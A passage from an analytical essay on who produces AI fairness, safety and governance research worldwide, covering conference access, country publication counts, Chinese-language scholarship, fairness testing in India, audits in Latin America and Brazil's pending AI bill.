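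But the general concentration of AI research cannot explain China's small share of fairness papers. China came second in the 2020 ranking of machine learning papers, yet researchers there led about one in 80 of the general fairness papers in Shrestha's collection. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that Chinese researchers concentrate on systems close to deployment. Language may also be a factor, because their search would have missed most of the Chinese academic papers on AI ethics. Counts of AI safety and governance research have the same problem.

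### What a venue does to the count

Critics often blame conferences for the dominance of Anglo-American and Global North authors. Conferences matter more in computer science than in most subjects because researchers publish much of their work at them. A conference can favour some authors through its location, its fees, the visas needed to attend, the language of its papers and the people who select them.

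A conference's location seems to affect who takes part less than one might expect. In *How international are international computing conferences?*, Garcia Lopez, López Alet and colleagues (2026) studied 9,712 papers from 13 computer systems conferences between 2012 and 2024. USENIX ATC met only in North America, yet the share of its papers from Asia, mainly China, rose from nearly 5% to about 63%. EuroSys always meets in Europe but still has many American participants. SIGCOMM and ASPLOS move between continents but have remained mostly American.

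These conferences are a poor model for Africa or Latin America, which the analysis does not treat separately, because Chinese laboratories could pay for flights to the United States that a doctoral student in Accra often can't afford. The study still shows that distance is not a major obstacle for well-funded researchers, and that moving a conference will not by itself change who publishes there.

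FAccT met in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024, a year after meeting in Chicago. Brazilian researchers could attend without a visa. So could citizens of every European Union country and of many countries in Africa, Asia and Central America, according to ACM FAccT's guidance for travellers. Brazil had also just extended its visa exemption for Americans, Canadians and Australians. Everyone else needed a visitor's visa, which usually meant visiting an embassy or consulate.

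The organisers arranged for a Brazilian institute to write letters of support for visa applicants who needed one from a local body, and they offered to refund the registration fee if Brazil refused a visa. Brazilian embassies did not refund their own fee. Authors with an accepted paper could ask for a letter before registering, but everyone else had to register first.

Holding the conference in Rio had some effect on the programme. ACM FAccT listed a session on feminist AI in Latin America, whose eight organisers all named at least one Latin American country in their affiliations. *Akal Badi ya Bias*, a paper with a Hindi title, won a best paper award (Microsoft, 2024). Neither fact shows that more authors from the South published at FAccT. Showing that would require comparing the authors' countries in Rio with those in Chicago. Septiandri and colleagues cover papers only up to 2022, and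 Shrestha and colleagues do not separate FAccT papers by year, so neither study allows this comparison.

ACM EAAMO, a related conference on algorithms and access to opportunity, met in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, in October 2024. Participants came from 19 countries, with the United States among the largest groups, according to the conference's *eaamo at a glance 24*. Meeting in Mexico makes travel easier for Mexicans, but it does not fund the research that precedes a conference.

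The complaints continued after Rio. In August 2025, *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* called on FAccT and AIES, another conference on AI ethics, to let authors publish without attending in person and to create special tracks for research on the Global South. Remote publication seems the better idea because authors would not need a visa or air fare, whereas reviewers might send all work from Africa to a special track.

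*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) lists language barriers and travel costs as limits on access to the top venues. It also warns that in joint projects the Southern partner may supply the data and local contacts while the Northern partner controls publication and credit. Where that happens, a first-author count will show Northern leadership of work that depended on people elsewhere.

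These counts may miss researchers who write in Portuguese or Chinese for local journals. Lenders and Oloo excluded everything not in English, and they note that their databases may not systematically cover Southern publications. Shrestha and colleagues say they cannot fully separate a real shortage of Southern research from poor coverage of it, but they doubt that better coverage would reverse the imbalance. They are very likely right about the American lead, since the American figure is nearly seven times the Chinese one, but database coverage could largely explain smaller gaps, such as the one between Brazil and Italy.

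At computer systems conferences, the geographic makeup of programme committees has changed more slowly than that of authors. Garcia Lopez and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2024, Asia's share of the USENIX ATC programme committee was 38 percentage points below its share of the papers, while North America's was 32 points above. Most of the other systems conferences had smaller gaps in the same direction. The researchers did not study FAccT, so whether its committees also lag is an open question.

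Chan and colleagues argue that including more people from poor countries achieves little while the power to decide stays where it was. They give the example of 62 corporate AI laboratories run by four American companies. 68% of the laboratories were outside the United States, but 68% of the staff worked inside it. On their view, a conference could double its number of African authors and the same people could still decide which questions about fairness are worth asking.

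## Publication counts in AI safety and governance, and the place of Chinese scholars

Researchers at Chinese institutions lead very few papers on general fairness, but they produce a much larger share of the research on AI safety and governance. Estimates of that share depend mostly on how broadly the field is defined. In the counts below that allow a comparison, there are between 56 and 93 Chinese papers for every 100 American ones. The United States and Britain together account for about a quarter of the papers in one count and about 60% in another.

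### What the counts include

The largest count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of CSET at Georgetown University. Its Research Almanac covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and counts an article for a country if at least one author works there. The United States has 11,829 articles (21% of the total), China has 6,772 (12%), Germany has 2,588 (5%), and the United Kingdom and India have 4% each.

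ETO defined AI safety very broadly. *Still a drop in the bucket*, a report on an earlier edition of the data, explains that ETO trained a machine learning model to pick out research commonly linked to safety, security and related concerns, and that the totals are estimates because the model makes mistakes. The research clusters ETO singled out in an earlier report, *The state of global AI safety research*, included data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), gender bias and ways of explaining a model's decisions. Much of this is computer science about making models reliable, and some of it would also count as fairness research. Someone who takes AI safety to mean preventing human extinction would probably consider most of it off topic.

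In Beijing, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a similar count for the *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*. They searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for papers on safety and governance themes and compared 40 countries. The United States had 28% of the papers and China 26%. Germany came third, having overtaken Britain. China ranks first in the index's overall score, but that score combines 43 indicators of AI development, policy and public attitudes, so it does not show a lead in research. Chinese national and Beijing city grants paid for the index, so national pride is unlikely to explain the United States' slight lead in papers.

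The Beijing team defines governance research even more broadly than ETO defines safety research. The team classed about 14% of all AI publications in 2024 as governance research, and counted more than 200,000 AI publications in the most recent year. That would be some 28,000 governance papers in one year, about half as many as the safety papers ETO found in six years.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), a South Korean team, drew the field more tightly in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*. They looked for research on the uses of AI that the European law bans or treats as high-risk, such as predictive policing, credit scoring and the assessment of students. The Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, held more than 220,000 studies on AI in October 2024, of which about 6,000 mentioned governance or regulation. Narrowing the search to the Act's categories and discarding irrelevant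 papers by hand left 510. Kim and colleagues assigned each to the country of its corresponding author, the one who deals with the journal: 84 to the United States, 76 to China, 40 to England and 27 to Australia. (They list Scotland and Wales separately, and adding them could bring Britain to around 50.)

China's strong showing in that count is due in large part to education, the largest category, where it had 35 papers and the United States had 32. The search terms may have contributed to this. Kim and colleagues searched for "regulation" together with "education", and one of the most common keywords in the papers they kept was "self-regulated learning", psychologists' term for students' management of their own study. Some of these papers are therefore probably about study habits and contain little about law. In essential services such as insurance and health care, American authors had seven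 papers and Chinese authors had two.

Critics of Oxford and San Francisco usually have a smaller field in mind. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering it. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and selected 1,105 of the 3,437 results for review. AI is the most prominent danger in this literature, with climate change close behind. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications. Those in Germany, Australia and Canada also contributed a substantial number, and the vast majority of authors worked in OECD countries, which do not include China.

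This result is partly circular. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a book he co-edited in 2008 made "global catastrophic risk" well known, so a search for the two phrases finds people who have adopted Oxford's vocabulary. It would miss a Chinese engineer who writes about losing control of AI but uses other terms. The search was still a fair test of who belongs to this community of researchers, and it showed that most of them work in two countries.

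### A baseline from political science

A share of 25% or 60% is hard to judge without knowing how concentrated neighbouring subjects are. Roger, Jordana and colleagues (2022), in *Global Governance Research*, provide a baseline from a field that has studied treaties, international organisations and cross-border rules for decades. They collected 5,012 journal articles from 1975 to 2019 and recorded where each first author worked. Almost 21% worked in the United States and about 17% in Britain. Europe as a whole, including Britain, had 49%. Less than 14% worked in the Global South, defined as countries outside the OECD, although Asia's share, and especially China's, was growing.

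| Count | Field | United States | China | United Kingdom | Chinese papers per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, all articles | AI safety in English, 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 4% | 57 |
| ETO, top-cited articles | the same | 30% | 16% | 6% | 56 |
| Zeng and colleagues | AI governance in computer science, 40 countries | 28% | 26% | behind Germany | 93 |
| Kim and colleagues | Uses of AI covered by the EU AI Act | 16% | 15% | 8% (England) | 90 |
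| Jehn and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | about 60% with the UK | not among the leaders | about 60% with the US | – |
| Roger and colleagues | Global governance in general, 1975–2019 | 21% | – | 17% | – |

The two countries produce 38% of the papers on global governance in general, a larger share than in ETO's count of AI safety papers or the Korean count of AI governance papers. By that standard, the broad AI field is not unusually Anglo-American, but the study of catastrophic risk is extremely so. The comparison slightly understates how Anglo-American the AI field is, because computer scientists wrote a large part of the AI papers and China publishes an enormous amount of computer science, whereas political scientists study global governance.

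Britain is almost level with the United States in research on global governance, but far behind China in every count of AI research that includes both countries. If "Anglo-American" means that British and American researchers lead together, the term fits research on global governance better than research on AI, except for AI research on catastrophic risks.

### Missing addresses

The shares of the ten leading countries in the almanac add up to only 57%. Their combined share must actually be lower, since an article with American and Chinese authors counts once for each country. Authors in other countries wrote some of the rest, but ETO warns that it lacks affiliations for some articles. These count toward the total used to calculate the table's shares, but not toward any country's count.

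The effect on the shares could be large. The United States has 37% of the ten leading countries' entries, China 21% and Britain 8%. These figures overstate each country's share of the world total because they leave out every other country, while the 21% figure for the United States is probably too low. The Beijing percentages cover 40 countries with known addresses, so they are more comparable to the 37% than to the US figure of 21%. ETO's count may therefore give the United States a larger share than the Beijing count does, although comparing 21% with 28% suggests the opposite.

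The number of Chinese papers per 100 American ones is a safer guide, because missing addresses don't affect the ratio if they are equally common in both countries. They may not be, but this is a smaller assumption than treating all unlabelled articles as written outside the leading countries.

Missing addresses may also explain much of the American advantage among highly cited articles, which ETO defines as the most cited 10% of each year's articles. The American share rises from 21% of all articles to 30% of highly cited ones. China's share also rises, from 12% to 16%, and the combined share of the ten leading countries rises from 57% to 74%. Either the highly cited articles have better address data, or more of them have international teams that are counted more than once, or both. As a share of the ten countries' total, the American figure rises only from 37% to 41%.

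About 14% of both American and Chinese AI safety articles are in the top-cited group, compared with 4% of Indian articles. Chinese researchers in this field are therefore no more prone than American ones to publishing papers that nobody reads, which is a common reason given for dismissing China's numbers. American articles have more citations on average, 48 against 36, which suggests that a few very famous papers pull up the American mean. Tsinghua University in Beijing has the most articles in the top-cited group, with 145, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 126.

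### Has the American share fallen?

In ETO's first set of figures, for 2017–2022, the United States had 40% of AI safety articles. It had 30% in the second set, for 2018–2023, and 21% in the current almanac. Its share of the top-cited articles went from 58% to 44% to 30%. Read as a series, the figures would mean that American researchers lost about half their share in two years.

The last step can't be a simple decline. The second edition covered about 45,000 articles, so 30% is roughly 13,500 American ones, compared with 11,829 in the current almanac. The newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, but is otherwise the same. If nothing else had changed, American researchers would have written about 1,700 fewer articles in 2024 than in 2018. Yet the almanac shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Both could be true only if American output fell sharply between 2018 and 2019,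 in a field that ETO says quadrupled from 2018 to 2023.

The underlying data, the model that selects the articles or the record of addresses must have changed between editions. When ETO published the second set of numbers, it called them "fuzzy estimates" and cautioned that a shift between American and European authors might mean nothing. The 40% and 21% figures are therefore not reliable as the start and end of a trend.

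China's gains on the United States are more believable, because the evidence comes from a single edition of the almanac. Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, over five times the American rate. The almanac doesn't give yearly totals, but if each country grew steadily, China published roughly 75 to 85 articles for every 100 American ones in 2024, well above the average of 57 for the whole period. Part of the difference between Washington's count and Beijing's may therefore come from the years each covers. Indian output grew even faster, almost sixteenfold, from a very low base.

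China's share of AI safety research is smaller than its share of AI research as a whole. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, puts China at nearly 36% of all AI publications in 2025, on provisional data, and the United States and the European Union together at under 25%. Hung divides credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with one author in China and five elsewhere gives China one sixth of a credit. ETO would give China a full credit for the same paper, so the two sets of percentages are hard to compare directly. But within ETO's own data, Chinese authors were also less common in safety research than in AI research as a whole. Language cannot explain this difference, because ETO applied the same English filter to both.

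### Work that no database counts

None of the almanac's ten most productive organisations in AI safety is British, although Oxford and London also contribute to the field. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Most of the others are American universities and companies.

Publication counts miss much of the work done in Oxford, London and Washington. Institutes such as GovAI, CSET and IAPS publish reports, briefs and blog posts on their own websites, and databases of journals and conference papers mostly don't include them. For example, officials might read Righetti's estimate for GovAI of the added risk of epidemics, but a count of journal articles would leave it out. The counts are therefore least reliable for the work in which critics say Anglo-American dominance is greatest.

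OpenAlex mainly records universities and does not distinguish the institutes within them, so Jehn and colleagues used their own knowledge of the field to identify four institutions that many of the most prolific authors on catastrophic risk belong to: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge existential risk centre and two small American non-profits, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Several of the team work at two of the four, so they were well placed to identify them. Jehn and colleagues add that this clustering makes it hard for researchers outside the United States and Britain to get started in the field.

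Research from companies is also less likely to appear in OpenAlex. Hung cites evidence that leading American AI researchers have been moving from universities to technology firms, so some of the apparent American decline in AI publishing could reflect where Americans now publish. Safety work at OpenAI or Anthropic could easily be undercounted for the same reason.

These omissions also affect Chinese research. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences produced its *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024) with 14 other Chinese bodies, including Fudan and Wuhan universities, a police university and the state academy for information and communications technology. A paper count would probably miss it. There is no catalogue of think-tank reports, so it is unknown whether such counts leave out more American, British or Chinese work.

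### Research in Chinese

Publication counts normally exclude papers in languages other than English, mainly because there is no good alternative. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), a study of scientific publishing from 2000 to 2023, uses only English-language articles, on the grounds that no source comprehensively indexes academic work in many languages. It acknowledges that China has a robust Chinese-language academic publishing industry, and puts English's share of academic publishing worldwide at between 80% and 95%, depending on the field, which makes the exclusion sound minor.

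The exclusion is substantial for AI governance. A search on the subject finds about 6,900 English-language articles in the Web of Science and about 3,000 Chinese ones in CNKI, the main Chinese academic database. If authors in China wrote all the Chinese articles, and the English ones were divided among countries as in the Korean count, China would have about 41% of the combined total and the United States about 11%. These shares are only illustrative, because the Korean count covers a much narrower set of papers and a fair count would also include articles in Spanish, Japanese, Arabic and other languages. Still, the choice of database alone could move China from second place to first by a wide margin.

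Researchers who measure Chinese science have rarely used both international and Chinese databases. *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018) lists 70 earlier articles on the subject, of which 59 used international databases, 25 used Chinese ones and 14 used both.

Many Chinese journals print an English abstract with articles written in Chinese. In *Research on the Data Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in a journal at Wuhan University, Zhou, Xiong and Ye (2025) of Renmin University in Beijing study Chinese and other policy texts to build a framework for governing the data that AI systems use. Wang (2025), in the journal of Hebei University, argues for "agile" governance, meaning flexible rules that regulators adjust as the technology changes. ETO leaves out articles published solely in Chinese, but it may still count ones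 like these, depending on how it treats a Chinese text with an English abstract. Readers who don't know Chinese can learn from the abstracts what these articles recommend, but they can't follow the reasons in the full text.

Translation also makes the subject less clear. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an English-language survey, points out that a single Chinese term covers both AI "safety" (preventing harm from AI systems) and AI "security" (protecting those systems from attack). A Chinese committee on the subject may work on data leaks or on what chatbots are allowed to say, which a Western reader might not expect from the words "AI safety" in a translated title. Concordia found that several industry associations had set up such projects, mostly about content and data.

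Concordia counted only safety research on the most capable models and on AI for science. It found nearly 15 papers a month with a substantial Chinese contribution in the half-year to spring 2024, up from six a month over the previous seven months. That comes to around 130 papers in 13 months, about a tenth of the rate in ETO's almanac, which uses a broader definition and averages more than 1,100 Chinese articles a year. Concordia's figures are more than two years old, and it made no matching count for the United States, so they can't be used to tell which country leads.

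### What outsiders misread

Chinese scholars' knowledge of English gives them an advantage as readers, but they are at a disadvantage as authors when they write in Chinese. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2020), a joint paper by researchers at Cambridge and three Chinese institutions, quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng's observation that Chinese researchers usually know English and can use everything published in it, while English speakers rarely have access to discussions in Chinese. One of the paper's examples is a book on AI strategy from the Chinese company Tencent, which received little attention in English despite its long passages on ethics and governance.

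Chinese scholars seem to take up Western work much faster than their own work reaches Western readers. Chinese papers on AI ethics, for example, cite many European sources.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues mainly argue that distrust between East and West over AI comes more from misunderstanding, and less from a conflict of basic values, than people generally suppose. They use privacy as an example. Chinese scholars had been writing about data privacy for years, and the government had banned more than 100 apps for breaches, yet many Westerners believed that China cared little about it. Chinese observers tended to equate the West with America and missed how different European privacy law is.

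Western newspapers also often described China's social credit system as a single score for each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe a patchwork of schemes in which financial institutions issue most of the scores and many of the measures target fraud or local corruption. They still expected reasons for concern about both the existing schemes and later ones. They also note that widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

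They offer two reasons why even real differences in values need not prevent cooperation. First, countries do not need the same standards for every use of AI. In health care, for example, different rules may be better because people weigh the trade-offs differently. Second, people can agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the philosophy behind it. They argue that there is a greater need for agreement on military uses and on systems that companies build in one region and sell in another.

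The examples are good evidence that serious misreadings happen, but weaker evidence that they cause the distrust, since two governments can understand each other fully and still be rivals. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues mention the surveillance of Uighurs, a Muslim minority in China, among the reasons for distrust, and better translation would not change that. They also concede that it is unclear how far academic alliances can affect the behaviour of powers like the United States and China. Their paper covers only Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. They justify this by the outsized influence of these regions, and say that a full analysis would have to include the rest of the world.

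The paper gives less space to more practical obstacles, though these are easier to address. Distance and immigration rules keep researchers apart, as visas do at fairness conferences. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend translating key documents, publishing in several languages and exchanging researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng later ran yearly workshops, the third in December 2022, according to the Cambridge centre's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023). Ó hÉigeartaigh told the magazine Noema, for *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, that his model was the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking throughout the Cold War.

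### Chinese institutions writing in English

Chinese institutions have begun to publish more for readers abroad. The AGILE Index and the Shanghai report both came out in English. Fudan University's platform for AI governance research invites scholars from China and elsewhere. *Advancing Global AI Innovative Governance Research in the Intelligent Age* describes the platform's aim as a Chinese approach "capable of engaging in international dialogue", and also stresses the university's service to national strategies. That commitment is relevant to interpreting Fudan's work, as CSET's concern with American security is to interpreting CSET's.

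Concordia's survey reached Western readers by another route. Concordia's staff read the Chinese papers and policies, summarised them in English, briefed groups such as the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind, and received coverage in Politico. Intermediaries like this can reach policymakers much faster than hundreds of journal articles, but they also decide which Chinese research foreigners hear about. Concordia chose to focus on risks from the most advanced models, explicitly following the 2023 British summit, so Chinese work on data governance or agile regulation, such as Zhou and Wang's, fell outside the survey's main subject.

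Co-authorship could be a more direct route. Zeng and colleagues found that 14.7% of AI governance papers had authors from more than one of the 40 countries they studied, and that China was among the six countries with the most such papers. But the papers come from a computer science bibliography, so a Chinese researcher may have several American co-authors on the robustness of image classifiers without ever meeting anyone who drafts policy in Washington.

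Yi Zeng is the clearest case of a Chinese scholar who takes part in both debates. He leads the AGILE Index, co-wrote the Cambridge paper and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to the index's biography of him, he has served on expert groups on AI for the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and on two Chinese national committees. If international bodies keep turning to the same few scholars, China could have very few people speaking for it abroad, despite its thousands of papers on AI safety.

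## Fairness tests and audits in India and Latin America

Most fairness papers come from American institutions. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, argue that tests devised there often won't work in India because they depend on institutions that India lacks. Their example is facial recognition. In the United States, evidence that it served some groups worse than others led to bans and moratoria because researchers could get data, companies responded to complaints, some officials understood the technology and journalists kept up the pressure. Without those conditions, a researcher could find the same bias without prompting any action.

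### What the experts in India described

Sambasivan and four colleagues at Google Research interviewed 36 experts, all with at least ten years' experience of working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists, six worked in law or public policy, and most of the rest were social scientists. Two thirds lived in India. The team also studied news reports, policy documents and research on Indian systems dating back to 2009, which it treats as the year Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, began.

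The team chose the experts for their knowledge of the communities they spoke for. The experts' accounts are good evidence of how systems go wrong, but not of how often each failure happens.

Researchers rarely state the basic assumption that each record in a dataset stands for one person, but it fails in India. Indian women often borrow phones, and many people use several SIM cards. In door-to-door surveys, the male head of a household may answer for his wife, and the surveyor records the answers as hers. About half the population had no internet access at the time, mainly women, villagers and Adivasis (India's indigenous peoples). Rickshaw drivers sometimes cancelled a ride in the app and took the passenger for cash, so the trip disappeared from the data.

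Fairness research mostly compares people by race and gender, but caste and religion are also major grounds of discrimination in India. The usual clues to a person's group don't always work there. American postcodes often indicate race because of past segregation, while a single Indian postcode can cover both slums and expensive houses. Surnames often reveal caste or religion, but India has no large public dataset of names like the one from the American census. One supplier of facial recognition to police in eight Indian states tried to reduce bias by retraining a Western model on photographs of film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned.

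People harmed by a system had few ways to complain. When a blind passenger chose to pay electronically, the driver insisted on cash and left, and the app offered no way to report him. In welfare schemes, automation removed the local officials who used to sort out mistakes. One researcher said that when a central server makes the decisions, people don't know why their payments stopped or whom to ask.

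### A lending model that passes its test

These failures combine in Indian lending apps. Many applicants have no credit history, so the apps assess them using their messages, calls and contacts. Sambasivan and colleagues report that popular apps treated phoning parents daily, storing more than 58 contacts and playing car-racing games as good signs.

Suppose a lender checks its model for "equal opportunity", a standard fairness test. Among people who would repay a loan, the model should approve the same share of each group:

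P(approved | would repay, woman) = P(approved | would repay, man)

The numbers in this example are invented. A district has 1,000 men and 1,000 women who would repay a loan, but far more of the men than the women have their own phone with enough history for the model to score them.

| Illustrative numbers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay a loan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have phone records | 900 | 400 |
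| Approved | 720 | 320 |
| Approval rate among those with records | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate among all who would repay | 72% | 32% |

The lender tests the model on its own records, finds a rate of 80% for both sexes and declares the model fair. But across the district, a man who would repay is more than twice as likely to get a loan as a woman who would.

The test can also miss unfairness among people who do have records. Suppose that 260 of these 1,300 people are Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and that the model approves 130 of them (50%) and 910 of the others (87.5%). The total is still 1,040 approvals, and men and women can still have equal approval rates. The lender does not record caste, so it cannot calculate separate rates for Dalits and everyone else.

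Borrowing in someone else's name distorts the records further. One interviewee had studied women who took out loans in male relatives' names to avoid what they saw as bias against women, then repaid the loans themselves. These loans improve the men's credit records but leave the women without any.

The formula does reveal the gap when applied to all 2,000 people. But the lender would first have to find the 700 who are missing from its records, perhaps through a survey, and estimate which of them would repay. The lender has little reason to pay for that unless a regulator or an investor insists.

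### Audits in Latin America

Independent audits can catch such problems in systems already in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments by outside evaluators over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the Latin American public sector alone. By contrast, a British government study found 524 firms in the United Kingdom selling AI assurance, meaning checks on whether systems work as claimed.

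Galdon Clavell and Magaard wrote the paper for the Eticas Foundation, whose commercial arm sells audits, and they urge funders to make audits compulsory. They don't explain how they searched for audits, so they may have missed some, especially those in local languages. Still, even twice as many as they found would be very few for regions where most of the world's people live.

Their most detailed case is a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country, which they do not name for confidentiality. The government described the score as a child's risk of harm, but the model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, because this was the outcome it could predict best. A child whom the authorities had never noticed could be in great danger and still get a low score.

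The developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94, which describes how well the model ranks children across all possible cut-offs. Caseworkers used a cut-off that flagged the top 5% of scores, which included 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated. Only about three children in 1,000 were separated. For every 100,000 children, the model would therefore flag 5,000, including 219 of the 300 who were later separated, and miss the other 81. Fewer than one alert in 20 would identify a child who was later separated.

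Indigenous children received higher scores even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Their real risk may also have been higher, so the scores alone do not prove bias, but leaving the variable out made the difference harder to monitor. Foreign children received lower scores than citizens, probably because many had no national identity number and so hardly appeared in the data. This is the same failure as in the lending example.

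Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Outsiders have only the auditors' own account, which they can't check.

Its audit of Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient's condition may be getting worse, did become public. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right for 67.9% of the men and 39.3% of the women, and it missed a larger share of deaths among the women. The auditors had 2,874 records from a single hospital, so the figures for young patients probably come from few records.

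Outsiders have also examined systems without being invited. Academics in Buenos Aires studied the published method of a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta and found that its training data was contaminated. Two civil society groups brought a constitutional challenge to a facial recognition system used in Buenos Aires to catch fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that officials had used it to look up more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and in 2022 a judge ruled the system unconstitutional.

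Galdon Clavell and Magaard name several obstacles to more of this work. Standard test sets are mostly in English and a few other widely used languages, so a chatbot can pass them and still misunderstand its users. The developer may be on another continent, as with the child-welfare model, and beyond the local regulator's reach. The state may not be able to act on a correct prediction, for instance if nobody can carry a landslide warning to the village. Developers who fix their systems voluntarily get no contract or certificate for doing so. Where no law requires publication, the organisation that commissioned an audit can keep it secret.

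### Do the new AI bodies examine systems in use?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect no help from the AI safety institutes that governments have recently founded. They write that these institutes are designed to test the most advanced models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control, and that their mandates don't include monitoring systems already in use.

The paper offers little evidence for this claim. Its reference list contains no charter or work plan from any institute. Its main evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which it presents as the institutes' first report, although its references list a British government department as the publisher. In any case, a report about advanced models cannot show what an institute's mandate excludes. The claim seems plausible for Britain's institute, which the government set up to test such models, but the paper does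 not establish it for the others.

India's institute could be different. According to BasisPoint Insight's *World's Biggest AI Rulebook Is Already Being Rewritten*, the country's AI guidelines call for a safety institute and a governance group as part of a plan to handle many risks through existing laws and targeted guidance. An institute set up under that plan might well look at welfare or lending systems, but the call for one doesn't show that it will.

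Galdon Clavell and Magaard also claim more broadly that the gap lies outside the mandate of every institution created in the current wave of AI governance. This is too strong if it includes the regulators that enforce AI laws. Brazil's AI bill, for example, provides for a national oversight system, which the country's data protection authority would coordinate. But the bill isn't law yet, and under a late amendment it only authorises creating that system, as Folha Popular's *Senado aprova regulamentação da inteligência artificial; texto vai à Câmara* reports.

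### Brazil's bill and the European model

The bill, PL 2338/2023, owes more to Brazilian politics than its common use as an example of European law spreading to Latin America suggests. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed an earlier AI bill in 2021. The Senate thought it too lenient and asked a commission of legal experts for a stricter one, which Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced in May 2023.

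Like the EU's AI Act, Brazil's AI bill sorts systems by risk and bans those whose risk is excessive. But *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) found that Brazil, unlike the European proposal, also planned to regulate all AI systems in areas such as risk assessment, individual rights and security breaches. It described the bill as the most stringent version of the European law. The bill's 2023 text also prohibited discrimination based on social class and geographic origin, among other grounds, and both matter a great deal in Brazil.

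Senators then weakened the bill. The version that their committee approved in December 2024 made assessing a system's risk before release optional for all but generative and general-purpose systems, according to Aparecidanet's *Senado aprova regulamentação da IA* (2024). Opposition senators got social network algorithms removed from the high-risk list. The government's supporters kept the protection for artists and writers whose work companies use to train AI. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024.

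Brazil's AI bill has been in the Chamber since March 2025. In late May 2026, Chamber president Hugo Motta said he expected the committee's report on 9 June and a vote within the year, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*. On 9 June he postponed the vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. On 5 November the Chamber's record still showed no report or vote date, according to *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), by The Rio Times' automated newsroom. Any change by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate.

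Deputies also have a narrower alternative in PL 762/2026, a rival bill from February 2026. It concentrates on sectors where a mistake can lead to the loss of lives, rights or essential services, according to Diniz and Garcia Redondo (2026) in *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO*. In June, a committee approved a separate consumer bill that provides for human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). This bill is close to what the auditors want, but it is also far from becoming law.

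On 11 November Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the Chamber's report on Brazil's AI bill, said that lawmakers still had no established models to guide them, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that Brazil copied the bill from the EU.

Criticism of the borrowing also comes from the Global North. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, makes one of the harshest attacks in *How Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in Global South* (2026), which calls European-style digital rules "regulatory imperialism" because they raise costs and make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. LaForge's *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (2024), from another American think tank, argues more mildly that heavy licensing and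 reporting duties might suit Brussels or Beijing but hold back start-ups in Nairobi or Brasília.

But many Brazilian campaigners wanted a strict law, partly to resist colonial habits of thought. In its *NOTA TÉCNICA • PROJETO DE LEI N° 2338/2023* (2023), the civil society coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede warned that AI designed without transparency and diversity could entrench structural discrimination and "racist and colonial" perspectives. After the Senate vote, the consumer group Idec complained about the influence of technology companies rather than Europe, saying the companies had succeeded in getting important rights removed from the text, according to O Dia's *Organizações civis pedem mudanças nas regras para IA na Câmara* (2024).

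Latin American scholars tend to favor adapting AI rules to local conditions. In *AI Governance in Latin America* (2025), Julia Pomares of Di Tella University in Argentina asks whether the region is heading for a new Brussels Effect or an approach of its own. Lucas Costa dos Anjos, who published his argument in English and Portuguese, calls for rules specific to each jurisdiction in *The “Brussels Effect” and beyond* and argues that regulation and innovation are compatible.

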